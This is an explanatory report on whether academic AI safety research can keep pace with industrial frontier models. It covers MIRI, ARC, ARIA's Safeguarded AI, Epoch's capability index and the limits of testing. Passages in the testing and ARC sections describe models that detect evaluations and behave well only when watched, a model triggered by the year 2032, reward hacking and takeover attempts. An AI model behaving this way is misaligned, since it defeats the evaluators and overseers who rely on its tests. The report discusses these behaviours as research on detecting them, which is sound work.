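# Academic AI safety research and the pace of industrial deployment

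## Who does AI safety research and what keeping pace would mean

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It ranges from mathematical questions about what a reliable agent would be to testing the chatbots and coding agents that companies sell. University researchers produced most of the ideas behind modern AI, but private companies now build nearly all frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) and release new ones every few weeks. University research follows the schedules of grants, doctorates and conferences, so a paper may appear after companies have replaced the model it describes.

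Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, has complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier feels to him like three years in any other field. His remark appears in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, but the article mainly warns that a safety community that skips peer review and long training loses outside scrutiny and, with it, some of the public's trust.

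The main question is whether academic research (research led by people employed or enrolled at universities) can study the right systems and produce results soon enough for the people who build and oversee frontier models to use them. A narrower question is whether theoretical research is too slow for the problem, or too small a field to solve it, as critics claim. The answers to both affect what technical staff in companies, nonprofits and government institutes should work on.

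### The four sectors

Universities have plenty of interested students and the freedom to choose their own questions, but they lack hardware. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, reported that an academic with any computing access typically had between one and eight GPUs, the chips on which AI models train and run, while a researcher in industry might have thousands. In the same week, Princeton announced a purchase of 300 Nvidia H100 chips and Meta announced one of 350,000. These counts are from 2024, and the gap may have changed since. Pay also differs, though by less. Klyman and colleagues put the average American computer science professor's pay at $113,000 a year and that of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000.

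Most frontier models are closed. Outsiders can pay to send them questions but cannot look inside them or retrain them. A university group that wants to do either needs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by some months.

AI companies have the models and chips, and they pay high salaries. Access to models and chips is uneven within companies, though, and some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics do. Company researchers also need permission to publish, which has become harder to get.

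Nonprofits such as Apollo and Redwood Research try to work as fast as companies while keeping the freedom of a university, but they depend on a small number of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on the transition to very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the figure. The nonprofit sector also includes fellowship programmes, which are funded research placements of several months outside a degree. Applications to one of these, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs newcomers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years.

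A nonprofit needs the developer's consent to study a closed model in depth. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester with standing access inside an AI company. OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of this, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*.

Public institutes are government bodies that test models and advise on standards, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They have state backing and no product to sell, but they rely on companies for early access to new models and can lose it. In October 2026, thezvi's *AI #190* noted that the UK institute had regained access, so it had evidently gone without for a time. Staff move between all these organisations. Paul Christiano, the head of safety at the US centre, worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit from which the testing organisation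 METR later split off.

### How the division came about

The first organised work on AI safety took place outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and its technical staff worked mainly on theory until the institute turned towards policy and public communication in 2023. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and gave a reason for starting it when the systems it concerned might be decades away.

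Soares and Fallenstein compared their task to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised way to solve the game by laying out every possible line of play as a tree and working backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large for anyone to do this, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligent agents in general. They accepted that in many fields the application has come before the theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where a mistake can kill people.

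One of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems, naturalized induction, concerns a limit of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of learning. In that model, an agent receives one bit at a time from its environment and must predict the next, favouring simple explanations. The model keeps the agent separate from its environment, but a real machine is part of the world it is learning about and runs on that world's physics. Soares and Fallenstein had no answer to which possible worlds such a machine should consider, or what should count as a simple one.

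Until quite recently, most academics wrote AI safety off as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, was an exception. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) (CHAI) announced its launch under his leadership with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The funder, Open Philanthropy (2016), hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety an accepted part of machine learning and draw more researchers into it. It also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisors. Two years was a normal timescale for founding an academic field, but it is very long by the release schedules of 2026.

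Meanwhile, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had also begun employing safety researchers. Both offered more resources than a university and, at first, considerable freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side.

Transformer dates the change to about 2022, when both companies began to turn their models into products and to restrict what staff could publish. One anonymous former OpenAI employee described a review by policy, communications and legal staff who mostly commented on how a paper would look. This is a single account, but later reporting on DeepMind is consistent with it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo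 on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. The Financial Times also reported that the new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. Safety researchers write many such papers, although the embargo was not aimed at safety papers specifically.

People who wanted to avoid corporate review and academic delays built a separate system of nonprofits, training programmes and donors. They often publish first on LessWrong, a discussion site, or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where comments arrive within days. US federal agencies showed little interest in funding this research, so private donors paid for most of it.

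### Theory and experiment, inside and outside universities

This history makes it easy to confuse the distinction between theoretical and empirical safety research with the distinction between research done inside and outside universities. Theoretical researchers look for definitions, proofs or general principles for safe AI and do not mainly experiment on existing models. Empirical researchers train, test or inspect models to learn how they behave or how to make them safer. Both kinds of research can be done inside or outside a university.

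| | Academic | Non-academic |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | CHAI's models of a machine that is able to override its own off-switch | MIRI's work on induction for an agent inside its own environment |
| Empirical | Interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a trained model) at Harvard's Kempner Institute | METR's evaluations of frontier models |

The off-switch example comes from Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, and the other three come from the sources above. MIRI's place in the table matters most for the dispute, because the complaint that abstract work on agents came too slowly is mainly about a nonprofit. Complaints about slow peer review apply to universities, whose safety work is now mostly empirical. Funding does not determine which column a project belongs in. CHAI was funded by a philanthropic grant but counts as academic because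 professors led it.

### How fast the frontier moves

Any claim about keeping pace needs a measure of how fast industry is moving. A single test, or benchmark, is a poor measure because within one to three years the best models score close to the maximum, and their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

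The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models much better, but it separates models over a narrower range, and those far above or below its difficulty all score near 100% or near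 zero.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Two models that were never evaluated on the same test can be compared through other models that were evaluated on both tests. By convention, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two. A ten-point gain does not necessarily represent the same increase in skill everywhere on the scale.

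Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, and members of the company's safety team worked on the paper, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

Epoch AI has used the index to count how often the best model changes. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 changes in the lead through June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

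The count somewhat overstates the turnover. Epoch treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error, and says that several models would have led for moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference. Some changes were also between models from the same company. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and its GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro. The seven weeks are best read as the typical time before a model scores at least slightly higher than the current leader.

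Releases have not slowed since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's compilation of vendors' announcements, lists eight releases from four developers between 9 and 18 November, though two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

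### Four measures of pace

Research could keep up with the frontier in some respects and fall behind in others. The volume of work, whether in papers, researchers or money, is the easiest to count, but it can grow quickly while most of the new work goes to questions that do not matter much.

Publication delay is the time between a model's release, or an experiment on it, and when the paper reporting it comes out. A three-month conference review lasts about six weeks longer than the median leading model stays in the lead. DeepMind's six-month embargo, where it applies, lasts longer than three such models in a row stay in the lead, so delay affects industry research too. Academics can share results without waiting for a conference, and most machine learning researchers now post preprints online before peer review. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people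 have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

The relevance of safety research depends on which systems the researchers study. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap on the ECI since January 2026 at 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A university group can therefore inspect and retrain an open model close to the frontier, but it will miss any behaviour that appears only in the newest closed models. A paper on last year's model may still hold for this year's if the flaw it describes comes from a training method that every developer still uses. The relevance of theoretical work depends instead on whether its assumptions fit the machines that companies went on to build. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, picked problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to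 face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

Uptake is the use of a research result in training, testing or running a deployed system. Prompt, relevant papers can have no effect on these systems, and engineers can find what they need in an old paper. Uptake is the most important measure for safety, but it is also the hardest to observe because much of the evidence is held by companies that restrict what their staff may publish.

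## Whether theoretical safety research is too slow

The argument that theoretical safety research is too slow has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Theory of this kind takes decades to mature.
2. AI systems capable of catastrophic harm will arrive within years.
3. Results about idealised agents do not transfer to neural networks, the trained systems that companies actually build.
4. So the theory will not be ready when those systems arrive.

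Theorists largely accept that dangerous AI systems may be only years away. In autumn 2023, most of the researchers at MIRI, the nonprofit behind much of the early theory, answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports a median answer of nine years and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. MIRI probably attracts people who expect AI to arrive early, so this is not a neutral sample. But other theorists have also found progress faster than they planned for. David Dalrymple, the first director of a large British programme on mathematical safety guarantees, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected.

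Whether theory takes decades is harder to judge, because no theory of this sort has yet been put to use. In 2013 MIRI began to focus mainly on agent foundations, the abstract study of what a reliable agent would be. A decade later Bourgon wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved faster on a narrower problem. In 2022 it introduced a method for predicting a neural network's average output, and about four years later it had a version that beat the standard method on one class of networks.

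The complaint about idealised agents applies well to some theoretical work. Solomonoff's model of learning, one of MIRI's starting points, assumes unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. ARC's theorems, by contrast, are about neural networks, though so far only untrained ones. Theorists can also sometimes predict what kind of machine will be built. In 2016, before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) existed, ARC's founder Paul Christiano suggested that human-level AI might come from a large neural network coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained by rewarding success. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, judged this a good description of AI in 2026. He was assessing his own prediction, but the passage he quoted supports his judgement.

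Even if all the premises of the argument that theoretical safety research is too slow were true, they would be a reason to abandon it only if other research could achieve the same goals in time, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded that none could.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI is the best-known group to have turned away from theory, but the first programme it declared a failure was practical. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research directions. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to late 2020 and 2021.

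Bourgon, who had just become chief executive, gave both technical and political reasons for MIRI's 2023 turn to policy and communication. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Meanwhile, the public had started to listen. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought this plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely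 than any other he knew of.

He thought it very unlikely that the alignment field as a whole would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) made the same point without singling out theory. Critics of theory usually make a narrower claim, that researchers should leave proofs for experiments, and MIRI's reasoning doesn't support it. If MIRI is right, experimental work will also come too late, so a theorist gains no time by switching to it. Even if MIRI is wrong about the pace of the field, its retreat is little evidence about theory in particular.

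MIRI's agent foundations researchers nevertheless lost their posts at the end of June 2024, and the team's members, including Scott Garrabrant, planned to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The decision process, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. Some alignment research continued at MIRI, though "much less than before", as a member of its communications staff told readers of a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024.

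One person at MIRI recorded a dissent in Bourgon's update. They thought that research was still the institute's main advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should use its agent foundations work to build frameworks for safety standards. They expected more from influencing decision-makers in AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years.

### What testing cannot certify

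Theorists have a reply to the slowness argument that does not depend on dates. Testing can reveal failures, but it cannot certify that very rare ones are absent. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries it n times on independent, representative inputs. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p only if a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate:

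$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \gtrsim \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, the tester needs three million tests without a failure. If one failure turns up, the total rises to about 4.7 million. At one failure in a million uses, a product that people use a billion times could still fail a thousand times. To show that the rate is low enough to expect only one failure, the tester would need three billion clean tests, three times the number of uses.

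The bound also stops holding when the model is used in conditions that differ from the tests. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Passing three billion tests with today's date would not show how that model behaves in 2032. According to Christiano, current AI systems can already detect when they are being evaluated. A model with the goal of being widely deployed would then behave well in every evaluation, and its results would be no evidence of what it would do afterwards.

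The calculation applies to random testing, but testers can do better by searching for inputs that are likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. Hilton's team compared such black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which also use its internals. In language models of one to four layers, the more sophisticated black-box methods outperformed the white-box ones. Hilton still thought white-box methods were more promising for this problem, but his experiments do not yet support that view. Tests are also useful without a certificate, because many of the failures that matter today are common enough to find by testing, and a developer can work on those without knowing the rate of the rarest ones.

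### Guaranteed safe AI

One way around the limits of testing is to prove that a failure cannot happen, or that its probability is below some bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes doing this for powerful AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model.

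Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. The world model would contain equations for power flow and a range of possible faults and demand levels. The specification might cap the probability of a blackout relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. If the controller is itself a neural network, writing the proof by hand may be impossible. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, therefore favours certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. An AI can find the function, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

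A proof covers every case in the world model, so it rules out one-in-a-billion failures as well as common ones. The approach has worked for ordinary software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put mathematically verified components, including the core of an operating system, into real vehicles. The components held up under sustained attack by testers, even in a manned helicopter.

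Ammann concedes much of what a critic would say. The effort of proving things has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and she is betting that AI will change this. As proofs become easier to produce, trust also comes to depend on the specification and its assumptions, which people still have to check carefully. A flawless proof based on the wrong model of a power grid does not ensure that the real grid will work. Someone relying on another organisation's proof also needs good reason to think it describes the system in use.

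A commenter on Christiano's post argued that formal tools allow rigorous reasoning once somebody has specified the possible states and defined failure, but cannot determine what a person meant or which consequences matter. For example, whether an employee has acted as a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, the effects on other people and whether the employee could have asked. The commenter doubted that any general, definable object captures all this. The objection matters little for a verified firewall, because engineers can say fairly exactly what it should block, but it is much more serious for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to include the people it talks to and what they want.

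The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme and the largest test of these ideas covered in this report. It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. £18 million of the budget was to fund machine-learning research to train specialised AI systems to use the mathematical tools.

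In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to think that he would probably select no team, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the required skills, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Fast AI progress had made the specialised machine-learning work look redundant and left the theorists with a larger share of the budget, whereas the slowness argument implies that theory would become obsolete first.

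Rapid AI progress also undid the programme's political plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that this progress disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, and Ammann now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where results come faster. One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director.

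By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools, but not all of it for applications. In a call that closed on 1 July, it invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027 and may well produce safer software by then, but it no longer aims to put frontier AI as a whole behind a gatekeeper.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC wants to use heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs, to estimate how a computation will behave from its structure. These arguments rely on reasonable assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent, which someone can correct later by showing why they fail. Mathematicians use such reasoning to predict how often patterns occur among the prime numbers, long before anyone has a proof.

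ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses an imaginary catastrophe detector to illustrate the advantage of understanding a model's structure over testing it. The detector raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. An analyst who knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of an alarm, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, while random testing of the whole detector would need about 10¹⁸. The benefit depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent, and the useful structure in a real network would be far more complicated. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network itself and perhaps as unreadable, so an algorithm rather than a human would have to use them.

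The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose simple reasoning suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. An ordinary sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would record 1 for those hundred inputs and keep assuming 0 for the rest until it had a structural reason to expect 1. This rule is sensible for examining a model that may behave well only when someone is watching, even though it looks perverse.

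ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that such an estimator need never do worse than sampling. In a simplified form, it requires an estimate G of the network's average output that satisfies

$$\left(G-\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

Here M(x) is the network's output on a random input x, and ε is the tolerance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and the estimator may use about as much computing time as those runs would. This version has a loophole, because the explanation that accompanies the network could contain the answer. ARC closes it by adding a randomly chosen question to the network's input and requiring the estimator to match sampling on average over all such questions. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will easily beat sampling on trained networks,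 which have plenty of structure to exploit.

So far ARC can do this for wide networks with random weights, which is how every network starts training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC's algorithms beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they often took longer to run because ARC had not tuned them for the hardware. They did even better on rare events. Sampling N times is useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N, but ARC's method sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N.

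The method does not yet work on trained networks. In an untrained network, the internal signals stay close to bell curves, and the algorithm tracks the simplest departures from them. Training produces more complicated departures, and the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag". Trained networks may also hide dangerous behaviour. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide a behaviour in the same way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

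ARC would still need a precise definition of good behaviour to train towards. The same researcher calls finding one the most neglected part of the agenda and does not expect to be able to test solutions for years. The commenter's objection about what a manager intended therefore applies to ARC as well as to guaranteed safe AI.

Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026, while continuing to work one day a week for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September he also joined OpenAI's boards and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.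 *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, includes a defence of the second bet. The argument is that a sceptic could once have doubted that training would ever work, because a network has too few parameters to memorise facts like "apples fall" and "pears fall" separately, and nobody tells it when to look for a general rule. Training finds good weights anyway, so a similar search might find good explanations. But ARC cannot yet explain even the tiny trained networks it has set as a challenge, one of which has 432 parameters, while frontier models may have trillions.

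Christiano, ARC's director, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, so by his estimate the slowness argument is probably right about ARC. He thinks the work is worth doing anyway, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and the field would then need a different approach within months or years. He guesses that the next few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He was recruiting when he wrote this, and none of these figures rests on a calculation that an outsider could check. But he thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

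### Whether the field lacks basic concepts

Some researchers defend theory because they think alignment is not yet a mature science. They compare it to physics in Aristotle's time, when more experiments would not have helped much because, without the concept of inertia, nobody knew what to measure. On this view, more machine-learning experiments would not supply the missing ideas, and neither would more machine-learning professors, especially while academic careers reward frequent publication. In an update, Bourgon similarly complains that most of the field works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away.

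Some evidence that theoretical safety research is too slow comes from the theoretical programmes themselves. ARC has built its agenda around the word "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of it. Its researchers also hope to detect when a model is producing good results for the wrong reasons, but *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has managed to turn this into a well-defined conjecture. It is not obvious that a larger experiment would close these conceptual gaps.

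But a shortage of concepts is also a reason to doubt that theory will arrive in time, since new ideas can't be produced on a schedule. MIRI worked on these questions for years without finding what it needed. Experiments can also suggest concepts, by turning up behaviour that existing ideas cannot explain. Christiano is sceptical that watching today's methods fail will suggest how to repair them. A model that tries to hack into a company to earn its reward and one that tries to take over a government might differ only in capability, so the first failure may teach researchers little new. Yet he says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" left for the most promising fundamentally new methods.

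## The case for and against doing safety research in universities

Most university safety research is now empirical, so doubts about theory do not settle whether a university is a good place to do it. People have debated this question mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their careers and money. Many of the writers were choosing a career or advising someone who was, and they often generalise from one department or company. The oldest essay dates from 2021, well before the current models.

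### What publication rewards

A 2022 forum post, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, called for safety to become a respected academic field. Simon, a commenter, objected that the need to publish pushes academics towards work they can do with current models and subproblems they can finish quickly, when the field needs people to work on the central difficulties. The post's author accepted that academics would sometimes optimise for the wrong thing, but thought well-defined problems would still help, because safety researchers at the time could hardly measure their progress.

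Another commenter, Steven, agreed that more academics should work on safety, but said it didn't follow that a given researcher would get more done at a university than at a nonprofit. He also wanted well-defined problems, and thought the field lacked them because nobody had yet found the right ones. He proposed deciding case by case where each project should be done, and the post's author agreed.

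Product plans may distort the choice of research problems at companies, just as the incentive to publish may at universities. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), which is about research on online platform safety, observes that technology companies pay people to do research that furthers the business.

The complaint about publication is partly testable. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training made up 72% of them. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Almost 94% relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. This roughly fits Simon's objection. However, the count sorts papers by venue, not by the researchers' employer, and company staff publish at the same conferences.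 It also can't show that the popular topics are the wrong ones.

### Distance from the companies

A former doctoral student in Germany makes a harsher case in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an undated essay that was online by March 2026. The essay argues that most academic safety papers never affect anything. It says people inside a company hear about problems as soon as they come up and can implement their own solutions, whereas academics often "stare at a wall, invent a problem" and spend years on it.

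One answer, given in the essay itself, is that fundamental research provides material for later breakthroughs, and nobody should expect a company to adopt it immediately. When a reader asked in the discussion below the essay how much the shortage of computing power mattered, the reply was that it was "a medium-sized deal". An academic can show that an idea works on a small model of about 7 billion parameters, but someone with a larger budget then has to like the result enough to try it at scale.

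Researchers could test whether most papers go unused by tracing papers into the methods that companies use. The essay offers only its author's impression. It also gives no comparable rate for papers from companies and nonprofits, many of which may also go unused. Without that comparison, a low rate of uptake for academic papers is little evidence of a problem specific to universities.

Doctorates are also slow, taking three to seven years depending on the country. A student who began a five-year doctorate when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have seen the lead on the ECI change 17 times by June 2026, with almost two years still to go. *How to PhD*, another undated forum post, warns that graduates may be "5 years behind everyone on the best mental models".

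Lawsen (2023) answered this kind of worry in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* by arguing that a doctorate is more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school. One of his examples was a recent paper by Collin Burns, who was then in the second year of his doctorate. Students can change models between projects, so usually only one paper goes out of date. His argument applies only to students who work on safety during the doctorate, because spending five years on an unrelated topic delays their safety work by five years.

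The most serious problem for universities is that companies decide what to train, what to release and when to stop. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This is a forecast from the minority who agreed to be interviewed, but if they are right, academics will not be able to test some of the most important models at all.

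David Krueger had already considered this argument when he took a tenure-track job at Cambridge. In his *AI x-risk reduction*, posted by March 2021 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), he called influence over deployment a good reason to join a company, though not a decisive one. When a reader pressed him, he agreed that a researcher would have more influence inside the company that builds the decisive system than outside it, but said it is hard to know in advance which company that will be. He also thought that radical changes in governance were probably necessary, and that technology companies were unlikely to support any that threatened their core business.

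### Freedom, legitimacy and reach

Saurabh Bagchi, a computer engineer at Purdue University, argued both sides in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, a pair of 2025 blog posts for Communications of the ACM. His subject was the security of machine-learning systems, which overlaps with safety. In the first post he made the case for industry, citing its computing power, data and large, well-paid teams. In the second, he replied that academics can adapt open-weight models at a fraction of the cost of training one, and that universities have a constant supply of new students.

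Bagchi preferred universities mainly because they offer more freedom of speech. Companies often forbid their staff, explicitly or otherwise, to look for flaws in products that earn money, while academics build their reputations by finding them. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in March 2025.

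Some of what Bagchi wrote weakens his case. He recommended combining a professorship with a part-time company post, but also said that people with company affiliations often can't speak freely about that company's products, so the professors with the best access may be the least free to criticise. He also noted that a fix has little effect until someone builds it into the product, which almost always requires the company's cooperation. His examples show that some researchers wanted to leave companies, but a nonprofit might have suited them as well as a university. A better test would be to count how many published flaws in commercial models were reported by academics, company staff and nonprofits.

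Independence also matters to governments deciding whose evidence to trust. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) pointed out that companies have a business incentive to make their models look robust. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, base academic authority on practices such as peer review and open methods, which let people trust a claim without trusting whoever made it. They think universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Krueger argued in a 2021 post that a professor at a leading university has higher status than a company scientist, and that other academics are less likely to see a professor as a shill. One reader who disagreed with much of the post found this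 its most persuasive point.

But status does not give academics knowledge of the systems. Chesterman and Loy themselves say that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or challenge the results of proprietary models. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at frontier companies were. A government that relied on professors might therefore get a forecast of slower progress, and it would be hard to say whether that came from their independence or from their distance from the newest models. Funding alone does not create expertise either. Steven, commenting on the 2022 post, suspected that a university given an endowed chair in the safety of advanced AI would spend the money on its professors' existing work and use the new label in its press releases.

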